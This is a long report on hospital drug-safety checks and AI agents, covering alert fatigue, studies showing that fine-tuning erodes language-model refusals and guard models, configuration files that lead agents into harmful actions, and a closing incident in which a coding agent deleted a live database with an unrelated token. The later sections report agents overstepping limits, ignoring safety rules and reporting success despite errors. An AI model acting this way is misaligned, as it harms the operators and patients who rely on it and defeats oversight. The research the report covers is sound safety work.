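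The data also end in 2019. Leapfrog has since changed the test's content and scoring, and hospitals have improved. The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 66% of hospitals met the group's standard for order entry in 2018 and 90% did by 2025. Since the pass mark is 60%, a hospital can meet the standard while its system misses 40% of the dangerous orders. Co and colleagues put recent average scores at about 75%.

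### How much depends on the EHR vendor

Hospitals that use Medi-Span run it inside EHRs from different companies, so a weak score could come from the EHR rather than the hospital's choices. Co and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of the variation in scores was associated with hospital characteristics. Size, ownership, location, teaching status and membership of a larger health system together accounted for 3.6% of the variation, and adding the EHR vendor raised this to 3.7%. Average scores for the four EHR vendors ranged only from 62.6% to 65.9%.

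Classen and colleagues had found a larger effect in a national study of 2,314 hospitals from 2009 to 2018. The average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%, and the EHR vendor explained 9.9% of the variation. Averages for individual vendors ranged from 53.4% to 67.4%. The vendor with the second-largest number of results scored near the bottom, so a hospital could not assume that a popular product would be safer.

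The two figures measure different things. The national study covered hospitals with many different drug databases, so some of the 9.9% may reflect which databases each EHR's customers tended to buy. Co and colleagues held the database constant. In their sample, 77% of the hospitals also used the same EHR, so differences between EHRs could explain only a limited share of the variation. If the hospitals using the second most common EHR, about a tenth of the sample, had averaged ten points below all the others, the EHR vendor would still have explained only about 4% of the variation, given how spread out the scores were. The 0.1% figure is therefore good evidence that the EHR did not cause most of the differences between these hospitals, but it doesn't show that all EHRs are equally safe.

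Besides local settings, the variation that the vendor does not explain reflects how carefully staff record diagnoses, how the hospital connected its systems, which version of the test it received, and chance. Hospitals in larger health systems did no better than independent ones, although Co and colleagues had expected the larger systems' stronger IT departments to help.

Results from within single health systems are more informative, since the hospitals in them share a vendor, a database and an owner. Co and colleagues cite preliminary results from the 2024 version of the test, in which scores ranged from 69% to 93% at the 17 hospitals of one system and from 26% to 89% at the 16 hospitals of another. Either the second system let its hospitals configure the software very differently, or it wrongly believed they all had the same protection. A central team could find out which by running the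 test at every site and comparing the orders each one missed.

### Why hospitals turn alerts off

No hospital would want every alert that Medi-Span can produce. Doctors who see too many irrelevant warnings stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue, and may then miss an important one. A hospital that turns off the least useful alerts could make the others more effective, even if its test score falls.

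Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined every drug-allergy alert that prescribers received in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, which uses a different EHR and drug database. There were 101,492 alerts for 9,111 patients, or about 11 per patient. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of these alerts, compared with 81.3% of all interruptive alerts at the hospital.

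Many of these overrides were probably reasonable. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as an allergy in the patient's record. The others were for related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had already received the drug after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely, because these patients had apparently tolerated the drug before.

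But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. The two rates would probably differ more if prescribers were weighing each warning. Some doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they expect these alerts and click any reason to get past them. So an allergy check that is turned on and passes the Leapfrog test may have almost no influence on what doctors prescribe. Patients' past tolerance and doctors' habits could both explain the high override rate, and Masud and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed.

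Interaction alerts have a similar problem, because most interactions do no harm. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* reports that pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts at five Australian hospitals and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) harmed the patient. If software had warned about all of them, more than 99% of the warnings would have been about combinations that did not harm the patient.

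Experimental evidence also suggests that fewer alerts can be safer. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues ran a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published in 2024 as *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. The units' software switched to showing alerts only for drug interactions that pose a high risk to intensive care patients. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders. The evidence review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* likewise found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted drug-safety software reduces both medication errors and injuries. The evidence that drug-safety software in general prevents injuries was weaker.

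Careful pruning of alerts can justify only some of the gaps in the Leapfrog results. The Dutch units kept the warnings about serious interactions. If hospitals in the United States had pruned as carefully, they would have low scores on minor risks and near-perfect scores on fatal orders. But Co, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *The tradeoffs between safety and alert fatigue*, followed 1,599 hospitals from 2017 to 2018 and found that the share of fatal orders caught rose only from 78.8% to 83.0%, while overall scores rose by eight points. They concluded that hospitals were not dealing with the deadliest orders first. About 10% of nuisance orders still set off alerts. Hospitals that alerted on at least one nuisance order scored three points higher overall, so some high scores may come from systems that warn too often.

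Some hospitals may turn off a check because they rely on pharmacists to catch the error before the drug reaches the patient. Classen and colleagues accept that this may partly explain the middling scores for duplicate treatments. But they note that in the real cases on which the test is based, patients were injured or died even though a pharmacist had reviewed the order.

Vendors share responsibility for these choices. A hospital that gets thousands of irrelevant allergy warnings may have no setting that turns off only the ones for patients who have already tolerated the drug. Co and colleagues want hospitals to turn on more types of check, but they say clinicians will tolerate this only if database and EHR vendors make the alerts more specific.

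### Do higher scores mean fewer injuries?

The Leapfrog test counts warnings rather than injuries, and Co and colleagues did not link their results to patient outcomes. They cite a study by Leung and colleagues (2013) that made this link for an earlier version of the test. The rate of preventable drug injuries was 43% lower for every five-point increase in a hospital's score. Classen and colleagues report that this came to about four fewer injuries per 100 admissions.

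This finding suggests that the missing warnings have consequences for patients, but it is much weaker evidence of how large those consequences are. The study covered 1,000 admissions at only five community hospitals, and its results are consistent with a reduction anywhere from 12% to 63%. Hospitals that configure their alerts carefully may also have more pharmacists or better training, which would prevent injuries regardless of the software.

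The estimate also becomes implausible over larger differences. The fully enabled product scored about 28 points above the average hospital in 2018. If every five-point increase reduced injuries by 43%, turning on every alert would prevent about 96% of injuries at the average hospital. More alerts are unlikely to help that much when doctors already override most of the ones they get. The result supports checking a low-scoring hospital for missing checks more strongly than it supports restoring all the vendor's settings.

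### Using the same kind of test on AI agents

The hospital evidence applies well to agents that can order drugs, because they depend on many of the same checks and a deployer can turn those checks off in the same way. For these agents too, a vendor's test of the product as supplied would not show which checks a particular site had turned off.

A warning is meant to make a doctor reconsider an order. If an agent places the order and receives the warning, the effect may depend on how the model responds to the text, which the hospital would have to test separately. A block, such as removing the spinal route for vincristine from the order menu, works the same way for a person or an agent, provided that the agent has no other way to enter the order. Leapfrog recommends that hospitals use such blocks sparingly, because few drug orders are wrong for every patient.

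Approval requests could also cause alert fatigue. If a hospital requires a nurse to confirm each action an agent proposes, and nearly all the requests are routine, the nurse may start to approve them by habit, as the doctors in Alabama did with allergy warnings. The hospital could check for this by including a few dangerous proposals for fictitious patients and counting how many the staff reject.

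Co and colleagues recommend that hospitals test AI applications for ordering drugs much as Leapfrog tests existing systems, at least once a year and perhaps more often. They expect AI tools to vary more between sites than rule-based software does, because local data affect their performance and can change over time. An agent's response can also depend on how a doctor words the request, so testers would need to word each order in several ways and record which safeguard stopped it. Before a hospital retrains the model or rewrites its instructions, it should know whether the model's refusal is the only safeguard against a tenfold overdose.

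## Retraining a model on local data and the loss of refusals

When a hospital retrains the Epic sepsis model on its own records, the main risk is a less accurate score. Fine-tuning a language model can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a lethal dose, because the same weights hold its medical knowledge and determine what it refuses. Researchers have found that this can happen even when every training example is harmless. The effect varies widely between models, and some have become safer after fine-tuning.

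### How fine-tuning changes a model

Suppose a hospital wants a model to write discharge summaries in the hospital's own format. Staff collect several thousand past records, each with the summary that a doctor wrote. The training program then repeats four steps:

1. The program gives the model a record and the beginning of the doctor's summary.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.
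3. The program calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the doctor's actual next token a low probability.
4. The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

Averaged over all N tokens in the doctors' summaries, the loss is:

L_task = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token | record and summary so far)

This formula has no term for refusals. Two versions of the model that assign the same probabilities to the doctors' summaries have the same loss, even if only one of them refuses to explain how to poison a patient. Nothing in the training stops the weights from changing so that the model no longer refuses.

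Training may even push the model toward complying with harmful requests. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa et al., 2026) cites earlier research finding that safety can depend heavily on the first few tokens of a response, such as "I can't help with that". Every response in the hospital's data begins by doing the task. Training makes the model more likely to begin that way, and this may carry over to harmful requests because the same weights process them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that many developers use, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It doesn't remove the problem, because the output depends on both sets.

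Qi and colleagues drew attention to this effect in 2023 by fine-tuning OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Later researchers have found the same effect in newer models.

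Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the new data or the training process itself causes the loss of refusals. They fine-tuned two small models on the same two collections, after removing anything related to safety. The share of 440 unsafe requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case. For one of the models, they then kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Fine-tuning on these answers raised the share much less, which suggests that the harm comes mainly from text that differs from what the model would have produced. A hospital usually fine-tunes a model because it wants such different text, so it cannot avoid the risk just by checking that its examples are harmless.

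One remedy is to add a safety term to the objective:

L = L_task + λ·L_safety

L_safety might be the loss on a set of harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or a penalty for changing the original model's internal response to such requests. λ (lambda) sets how much this term counts, and setting it to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. Raising λ protects refusals more strongly but can make the model worse at the local task or make it refuse harmless requests. The value of λ matters only where the two terms would change the model's weights in different directions. Even a large λ gives little protection against kinds of harm that the safety examples don't cover.

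### Models before and after fine-tuning

The most useful evidence compares a fine-tuned model with the exact model it was built from. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for two II-Medical models, medical versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3. The test consists of 2,345 conversations in Japanese, based on the Japan Medical Association's ethics guidelines, in which a user presses for something unethical over three turns. Two other language models score each response from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers average the scores.

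Medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of the version with 8 billion weights from 5.60 to 4.50, and that of the version with 32 billion from 6.40 to 4.85. The larger version started out safer but lost more. Anthropic's unmodified Claude Opus 4.1 stayed above 9 throughout. Across all 22 models in the study, the median score dropped from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third, so a hospital that tests a model only with single questions could miss much of the problem.

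Fine-tuning can also worsen behaviors other than refusal. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and a medically fine-tuned copy the same clinical cases in a clean version and a more difficult one. In one set, the patient's account contradicted the test results, as when a patient denied drinking but had blood tests typical of alcohol damage. The flip rate, the share of correct judgments on the clean version that the model reversed on the difficult one, rose from 27% (9 of 33) before fine-tuning to 50% (14 of 28) after.

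The researchers also changed a patient's sex, age or home area while keeping the medical facts the same. The original model changed its judgment in 6 of 40 pairs, and the fine-tuned one in 13. The samples are small, and if fine-tuning had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap as large as either of these about 7% of the time. Shen and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model did worse on every safety measure, but its score for extracting facts from emotional accounts rose slightly, from 0.05 to 0.27. The best model scored above 6. GPT-5, a much larger vendor model, had the same 27% flip rate as the original Qwen3-8B, so buying an unmodified product would not necessarily have avoided this weakness.

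*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest loss of refusals. Its benchmark, MedHarm, has 1,100 requests on subjects such as covert poisoning, overdoses and dangerous drug combinations. The unsafe response rate is the share of requests that draw any unsafe medical content, even if partial or hedged. A stricter measure, the actionable harm rate, counts only answers with concrete guidance, such as a specific dose. A language model scores the answers, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample for the first measure and 88% for the second.

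| Fine-tuned model | Starting model | Unsafe responses before | Unsafe responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, without Meta's safety training | 59.7% | 23.9% |

UltraMedical's actionable harm rate rose from 1.5% to 47.5%, so most of its unsafe answers were specific enough to use. But another medical version of the same starting model lost very few of its refusals, which means medical content alone can't explain UltraMedical's result. The choice of examples and the training method must matter too.

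Fine-tuned models outside medicine also show mixed results. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public models that others had fine-tuned, scoring each from 0 to 100 on several measures. Eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B averaged 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's own instruction-tuned version. One of the eight was the raw model, which lacked Meta's instruction and safety training, and without it the average loss was 3.1 points. Developers had deliberately removed refusals from some of the others.

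Four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B were slightly safer on average than the original, by 0.7 points, but their score for accepting harmless requests fell by 20 points. A hospital that counted only harmful answers would have missed these extra refusals, which could make an agent useless for legitimate questions about overdoses.

### Why two studies disagree about the same models

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) seems to contradict the MedHarm results. Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. Each prompt contained a description of a patient's room, a list of 11 actions and one harmful instruction, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medicine. The model could refuse or reply with actions in a fixed computer format. The violation rate is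 the share of responses to 270 such instructions that another language model judged to break the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

Medical fine-tuning did not consistently change the violation rate. The medical model had a lower rate than its general counterpart in 7 of 14 pairs, and the average drop of 3.4 percentage points could easily have occurred by chance. The UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts and the Aloe models were less safe, the reverse of what Li and colleagues had reported for both.

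Most of the disagreement about Aloe comes from which starting model it is compared with. Li and colleagues compared it with a version of Llama that had no safety training. That version gave unsafe responses to 59.7% of requests, and Aloe did clearly better at 23.9%. But Aloe is much less safe than Meta's Instruct version, which had a rate of 1.6% and which a hospital would be more likely to use. The general counterpart in the robot study was probably also an instruction-tuned model, since the raw version follows commands poorly. If so, the two studies agree that a site would lose safety by choosing Aloe over the vendor's own version.

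The disagreement about UltraMedical is harder to explain. Li and colleagues tested the version built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, while Nakao and Takemoto found lower violation rates in UltraMedical models built on Llama 3 and on Llama 3.1. A difference in size or starting model therefore probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

The tests differ more. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused nearly all the written requests in MedHarm, so fine-tuning could hardly improve it. In the robot study, all 17 models in the Llama family had violation rates above 60%, so they had much less safety to lose and more room to improve. Nakao and Takemoto point to earlier evidence that refusals carry over poorly from conversation to structured commands. A model fine-tuned on medical questions might also be worse at producing valid robot commands, which could lower its violation rate without making it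 more cautious. Their check on harmless instructions counted only explicit refusals, so it would not have revealed this.

Chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model several times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of examples. After four passes through the data, one copy fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and another 82%. A nine-point gap could reverse the result for a model that changed only slightly, such as Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B, which had an unsafe response rate of 22.6% in MedHarm, compared with 20.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Variation of that size could not explain UltraMedical's 60-point rise.

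UltraMedical seems to have stopped refusing written requests for dangerous medical information while becoming somewhat less likely to carry out harmful robot commands. Deployers can't assume that a good result on one kind of request applies to another. They need to test the kind their own agent will receive, using the same requests before and after fine-tuning.

### Agents and the models that guard them

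The robot study comes closest of these to testing fine-tuned agents, because the models chose actions as well as words. The models generally refused instructions to steal or openly destroy things more often than instructions to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings, which look more like ordinary work. A hospital would therefore learn little about its agent by testing it only with obviously criminal requests.

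In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) examined what happens when the training data itself is harmful. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma3-4B, which processes images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it about unrelated subjects, and another model rated the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100.

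The average score for questions with images rose from about 1 to 71, counting the worst of three answers to each question, but reached only 41 for text-only questions. When the researchers used LoRA with far fewer trainable weights, the image score was 39 and the text score stayed near 1, so a text-only test would have missed nearly all of the damage. Scores also rose sharply when only a tenth of the training examples were harmful, so a hospital would have to screen old clinical notes for prejudiced remarks before training on them. Gulati and Raval tested answers rather than tool use, and they used deliberately offensive data, so their scores do not show how training on ordinary hospital records would affect a model.

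Many deployers place a guard model in front of an agent to detect harmful requests. Fine-tuning the agent does not change the guard, because the guard is a separate model. But a site might fine-tune the guard as well, perhaps to stop it from blocking legitimate questions about toxic drugs.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026). IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterward, when all its answers were too unclear to count as refusing or complying. Refusals by a second guard model, WildGuard, fell from 35% to 5%.

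These figures probably overstate the risk to a site that trains a guard on properly labeled examples, because Alpaca teaches a model to follow instructions, not to classify requests. Hossain and colleagues also counted refusals crudely, by searching the output for typical refusal phrases. By that measure, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B refused only 5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 15% after. But when Li and colleagues used LlamaGuard's own "unsafe" label, a smaller version of the model blocked 98.6% of the harmful requests in MedHarm. The Granite Guardian result is still a good reason to retest a guard after any retraining, since a guard that gives unclear answers may let every request through.

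### Repairs and their costs

A deployer can try to protect refusals during fine-tuning or restore them afterwards. The simplest approach during training is to add examples of harmful requests paired with safe answers. Li and colleagues credit such examples for the drop in Aloe's unsafe responses from 59.7% to 23.9%. They had no version of Aloe trained without the safety examples, so they could not separate the examples' effect from that of the other training or measure any loss of medical performance. Aloe still gave unsafe responses 23.9% of the time, so including safety data does not guarantee the level of safety that Meta reached with its own model.

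Safe examples can also help after a model has become harmful. Gulati and Raval trained their harmful model further on harmless answers, which reduced the harmful behavior more than steering, a method that adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. Neither method removed the behavior completely.

Another approach limits how much training can change the model. Hossain and colleagues recorded the internal signals that 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts produced in the original guard model, and found the directions that best separated the two groups. Their safety term penalizes any change along those directions. The training program also raises λ when the task and safety terms conflict and lowers it when they agree.

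With this constraint, Granite Guardian refused 75% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning, compared with 85% originally and none after fine-tuning without the constraint. WildGuard's refusals recovered only to 20%, compared with 35% originally. On four larger sets of harmful prompts, however, 9.2% of prompts succeeded against the original WildGuard, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the constraint. The exception was physical harm, where the success rate rose from zero to 10%. The researchers attribute this to having too few examples of physical harm in their safety data. They do not report how well the models learned the new task, so the constraint's effect on that learning is unknown.

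A deployer may have to patch a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. Han and Takahashi built a patch by comparing the original, safety-trained model's internal signals for harmful and harmless prompts. The patch is a small change to the weights that strengthens the difference between those signals. A deployer can add it to any model from the same family, or remove it, without further training. Han and Takahashi compared it with two earlier patches, SafetyLock and RESTA, on the eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B. Higher scores are better in every column.

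| Version | Safety | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned models, no patch | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

All three patches brought average safety above that of Meta's own model, but with SafetyLock the models refused many more harmless requests and lost most of their small remaining general ability. None of the patches restored the general ability lost in fine-tuning. Three of the eight models had a lower overall score with the new patch than without it, which the averages don't show. Small differences in the table mean little, because the three models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them.

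Aliev and colleagues leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attach a small second network. It reads the main model's internal signals, estimates whether a prompt is harmful and, if so, returns a refusal. Another program generates this network for each new fine-tuned model, so the deployer doesn't have to train it. In tests on versions of Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, the share of harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, while accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks stayed within 1% of its previous level on average. The network adds 3% to 4% to the model's size. This is the best result among these repairs, but a hospital would still need to test the network on legitimate questions about poisons and overdoses, which can closely resemble harmful ones.

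An ordinary guard model can be just as effective at stopping unsafe answers. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, gave unsafe responses to 61.8% of requests. When Li and colleagues put a small LlamaGuard in front of it, the rate fell to 0.1%, but the guard also blocked about 7% of ordinary questions from a medical licensing exam. A blocked user gets only a refusal, whereas a well-trained model might decline to give a dose and tell someone who has taken an overdose to seek emergency care. Putting the guard in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the score for such safe and useful answers from 96% to 1%.

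Written reminders to behave responsibly reduced violations much less. When Nakao and Takemoto added them to the prompts of the 17 least safe models, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, one medical model, medgemma-4b-it, refused 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

### Larger models and models hosted by a vendor

Most of these experiments used open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their results apply most directly to a hospital that runs a model of that size on its own machines. None fine-tuned a current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they cannot show how many refusals such a model would lose.

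There is some reason to expect that larger models also become less safe when retrained. The training objective is the same at any size, and the 2023 experiments found the effect in a model that OpenAI hosted. Greater size did not protect the II-Medical models. However, four models derived from Qwen3.5-27B in Han and Takahashi's audit averaged only 2.3 points lower on safety than the original. In the robot study, medical fine-tuning made the 4-billion-weight version of Google's MedGemma less safe but the 27-billion-weight version safer. These results do not show that larger models consistently lose more or less safety than smaller ones.

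Vendor-run models started out safer in the robot study, with a median violation rate of 24%, compared with 73% for open-weight models. A vendor may also screen the training data and test the finished model, as Microsoft does. These checks could catch a collapse like UltraMedical's but may not cover the hazards of a particular site.

A deployer has fewer ways to repair a model when the vendor keeps the weights. It can add safety examples to its training data and put a guard model in front of the finished system. It cannot constrain the update, patch the weights or attach a network that reads the model's internal signals unless the vendor allows it. Patches may also have worse side effects in larger models. Han and Takahashi's patch raised safety by 5.6 points on the Qwen3.5-27B versions but lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 7.6.

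The deployer can run the same harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning, regardless of who hosts the model. These tests can include follow-up questions and proposed actions as well as single prompts. Fraser and colleagues found variation between identical training runs, so the deployer should test the exact copy it plans to use and test again after each retraining. A block on the most dangerous actions in the ordering system still works after fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

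## Local instructions, add-on skills and tool permissions

A deployer can also change what an agent does without retraining it or altering the vendor's rules. The runtime sends the site's own text to the model with each request, so anyone who edits that text changes the agent's behavior from the next task onward.

### What an agent reads at run time

*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) lists the files that shape OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines. One file sets general working rules. Others cover the agent's personality and principles, facts about the user, notes from past work, and details of local tools, such as device names. A "heartbeat" file lists tasks that the agent checks at regular intervals without being asked, such as reading new email. Each installed skill adds instructions for using a particular service. The agent writes some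 of the notes itself, so its configuration can change even if nobody at the site edits the files.

The vendor's safety advice usually appears in the same text as this local material. If the vendor's rule is to ask before deleting anything and the site's rule is not to bother staff with routine questions, nothing outside the model determines which rule applies.

Tool permissions, by contrast, limit the agent whatever the text contains.

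### Why a vendor cannot test every combination

Suppose a product has 20 independent options, each of which a site can turn on or off. The number of possible configurations is:

2^20 = 1,048,576

Testing each combination for a minute would take almost two years, and every further option would double that time. One run of each would not be enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same text.

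A vendor could save time by testing the simplest cases. Only 1,351 of these configurations have three or fewer options turned on, and many faults arise when only two or three settings interact. But most local instructions are free text, so two hospitals may both add instructions for overnight work and write completely different ones. The vendor also can't see a hospital's drug policy in advance, or the notes an agent saved last week. It can test its own defaults and common combinations, but each deployer has to test the configuration it uses.

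### Harmless-looking settings that lead to harm

Nöther and colleagues investigated how often such combinations can lead to harmful actions. They took the 473 most downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and had a language model propose two to five harmful actions for each, 1,590 in total. For a skill that connects an agent to Slack, a workplace chat service, one such action was deleting messages in bulk. The researchers then looked for local files that would lead the agent to take the action without being asked. They simulated the tools, so the agent could do no real damage.

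For 75.1% of the skills, the researchers found at least one configuration that led to a harmful action. This figure doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers were deliberately searching for harmful configurations. They tried up to 125 configurations in each search, and successful searches took about eight rounds of five on average, so most configurations they tried did not produce the harmful action. They found no harmful configuration for 60.8% of the actions. An ordinary site, which isn't trying to cause harm, might see far fewer failures.

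A separate model judged 91.8% of the successful configurations harmless on their face, meaning they contained no direct instruction to do harm and no manipulative trick. That standard was fairly lenient. In the Slack case, one file scheduled a regular cleanup, while another described tidying up as a core part of the agent's job and discouraged it from asking for confirmation. A careful reviewer would probably have objected to the second file. The weather skill is more worrying because any site might write an instruction to check regularly for signs of extreme weather, and this one led the agent to issue unfounded warnings.

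Changing a single file was enough for only 8.3% of the actions. Most of the successful configurations changed two or three files, so a reviewer who approves each file separately could miss the problem. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, since the search built configurations one file at a time, but the Slack deletion clearly relied on two files together.

The model's refusals gave little protection. On a subset of 100 skills, the agent carried out 1.3% of the harmful actions when the user asked for them directly, but 38.2% when the researchers could vary the configuration. The number of attempts may explain part of this gap. A more basic reason is that a model can refuse a request only if it looks harmful, and here the harmful step came up during ordinary work.

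The main experiment used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters. Four other open models, tested on 25 skills, took between 32.5% and 75.3% of the harmful actions. The results don't show how a flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic would behave.

### "Clear the backlog before the morning round"

The agents in these simulations went wrong in four recurring ways, which one invented case can illustrate. A hospital's ordering agent can draft, sign, change and cancel drug orders, and send messages to staff. Overnight, 60 orders pile up because they need a pharmacist's check. A manager wants the orders ready for the doctors, so the manager adds "Clear the backlog before the morning round" to the agent's instructions.

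**Ambiguous instructions.** An agent told to "clear" a list of 60 orders could cancel them all, including an antibiotic due at 6 a.m., because that is the quickest way to empty the list. Nöther and colleagues saw agents delete files or messages in bulk because they interpreted vague instructions in the most extreme way and did not check what the user meant.

An agent may make further mistakes while trying to correct the first. Suppose it then notices that the antibiotic is missing and enters the order again, but for another patient with the same surname. To correct that, it cancels several of the second patient's orders and messages every ward about the mix-up. In one of the simulations, an agent sent a message to the wrong person and then sent many more emails. In milder cases, agents reported success despite errors, so the manager might arrive to find a note saying the backlog is clear.

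The hospital's ordering tool has a rule that a pharmacist must check every insulin order before anyone signs it. The pharmacist on duty can't check all the orders by morning, so the agent can't follow both the rule and the manager's instruction, and it should report the conflict. The simulated agents often did what the user wanted without mentioning the safety rule. One retrieved a warning that a command was unsafe, along with a safer alternative, but ran the command anyway.

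**Scheduled tasks.** The line seems useful, so the manager copies it into the list of scheduled tasks, to run at 5 a.m. every day. Nobody is in the conversation then to answer a question or withhold approval, and any mistake can recur each morning. Nöther and colleagues found that agents were reluctant to contact the user during scheduled tasks. Of the successful configurations, 68.7% changed the file that lists these tasks. Measuring how much scheduling adds to the risk would require comparing that figure with the share among configurations that did no harm.

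A better instruction would be "At 5 a.m., send the on-call pharmacist a list of all orders that have waited more than four hours. Do not sign, change or cancel any order." This version leaves much less room for an extreme reading and no longer conflicts with the insulin rule.

### Local instructions that made agents safer

The best evidence that instructions can improve safety comes from research on teams of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis and which to discharge. Either a single agent wrote the program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

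The agents' two goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. The test data covered 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 compared with $500 for a discharge. Even a program that treated only 27 of the patients with sepsis, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, and nobody else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers used the program's sensitivity as its safety score.

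Teams of agents usually made worse choices than single agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team scored 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two versions of Claude Opus and five points or less with two other Claude models.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program or to notice that it missed patients. When they noticed, they were less likely to fix the fault, because it lay outside the part they had been given. The researchers then tried changes to the team's instructions and estimated how much of each gain came from more testing, noticing and fixing.

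| Change | Gain over the ordinary team, in points | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |
| A group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| A written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| A named safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Both the specification and the lead | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and authorized to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. The specification had almost no effect on how often agents tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious in writing their own parts.

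Telling each programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety and should fix any safety problem it saw did not reliably help. Having agents review each other's work was also unreliable, even when the reviews focused on safety. A hospital with several ordering agents might therefore do better to make one responsible for checking the final list of orders than to add the same warning to every agent's instructions.

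A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score on the sepsis task, so some of the gain may reflect more treatment, at higher cost and with more false alarms. The experiment shows that instructions can move agents toward the safety goal, but not that the programs became better at identifying which patients needed treatment. The benefit also varied with the task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the lead and the specification each helped inconsistently, though using both worked better. All the models came from Anthropic.

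### An agent that broke its written rules

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had written safety rules for its coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24, 2026, the agent ran into a mismatched credential during a routine task in a test version of the company's system. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live customer database, as the founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

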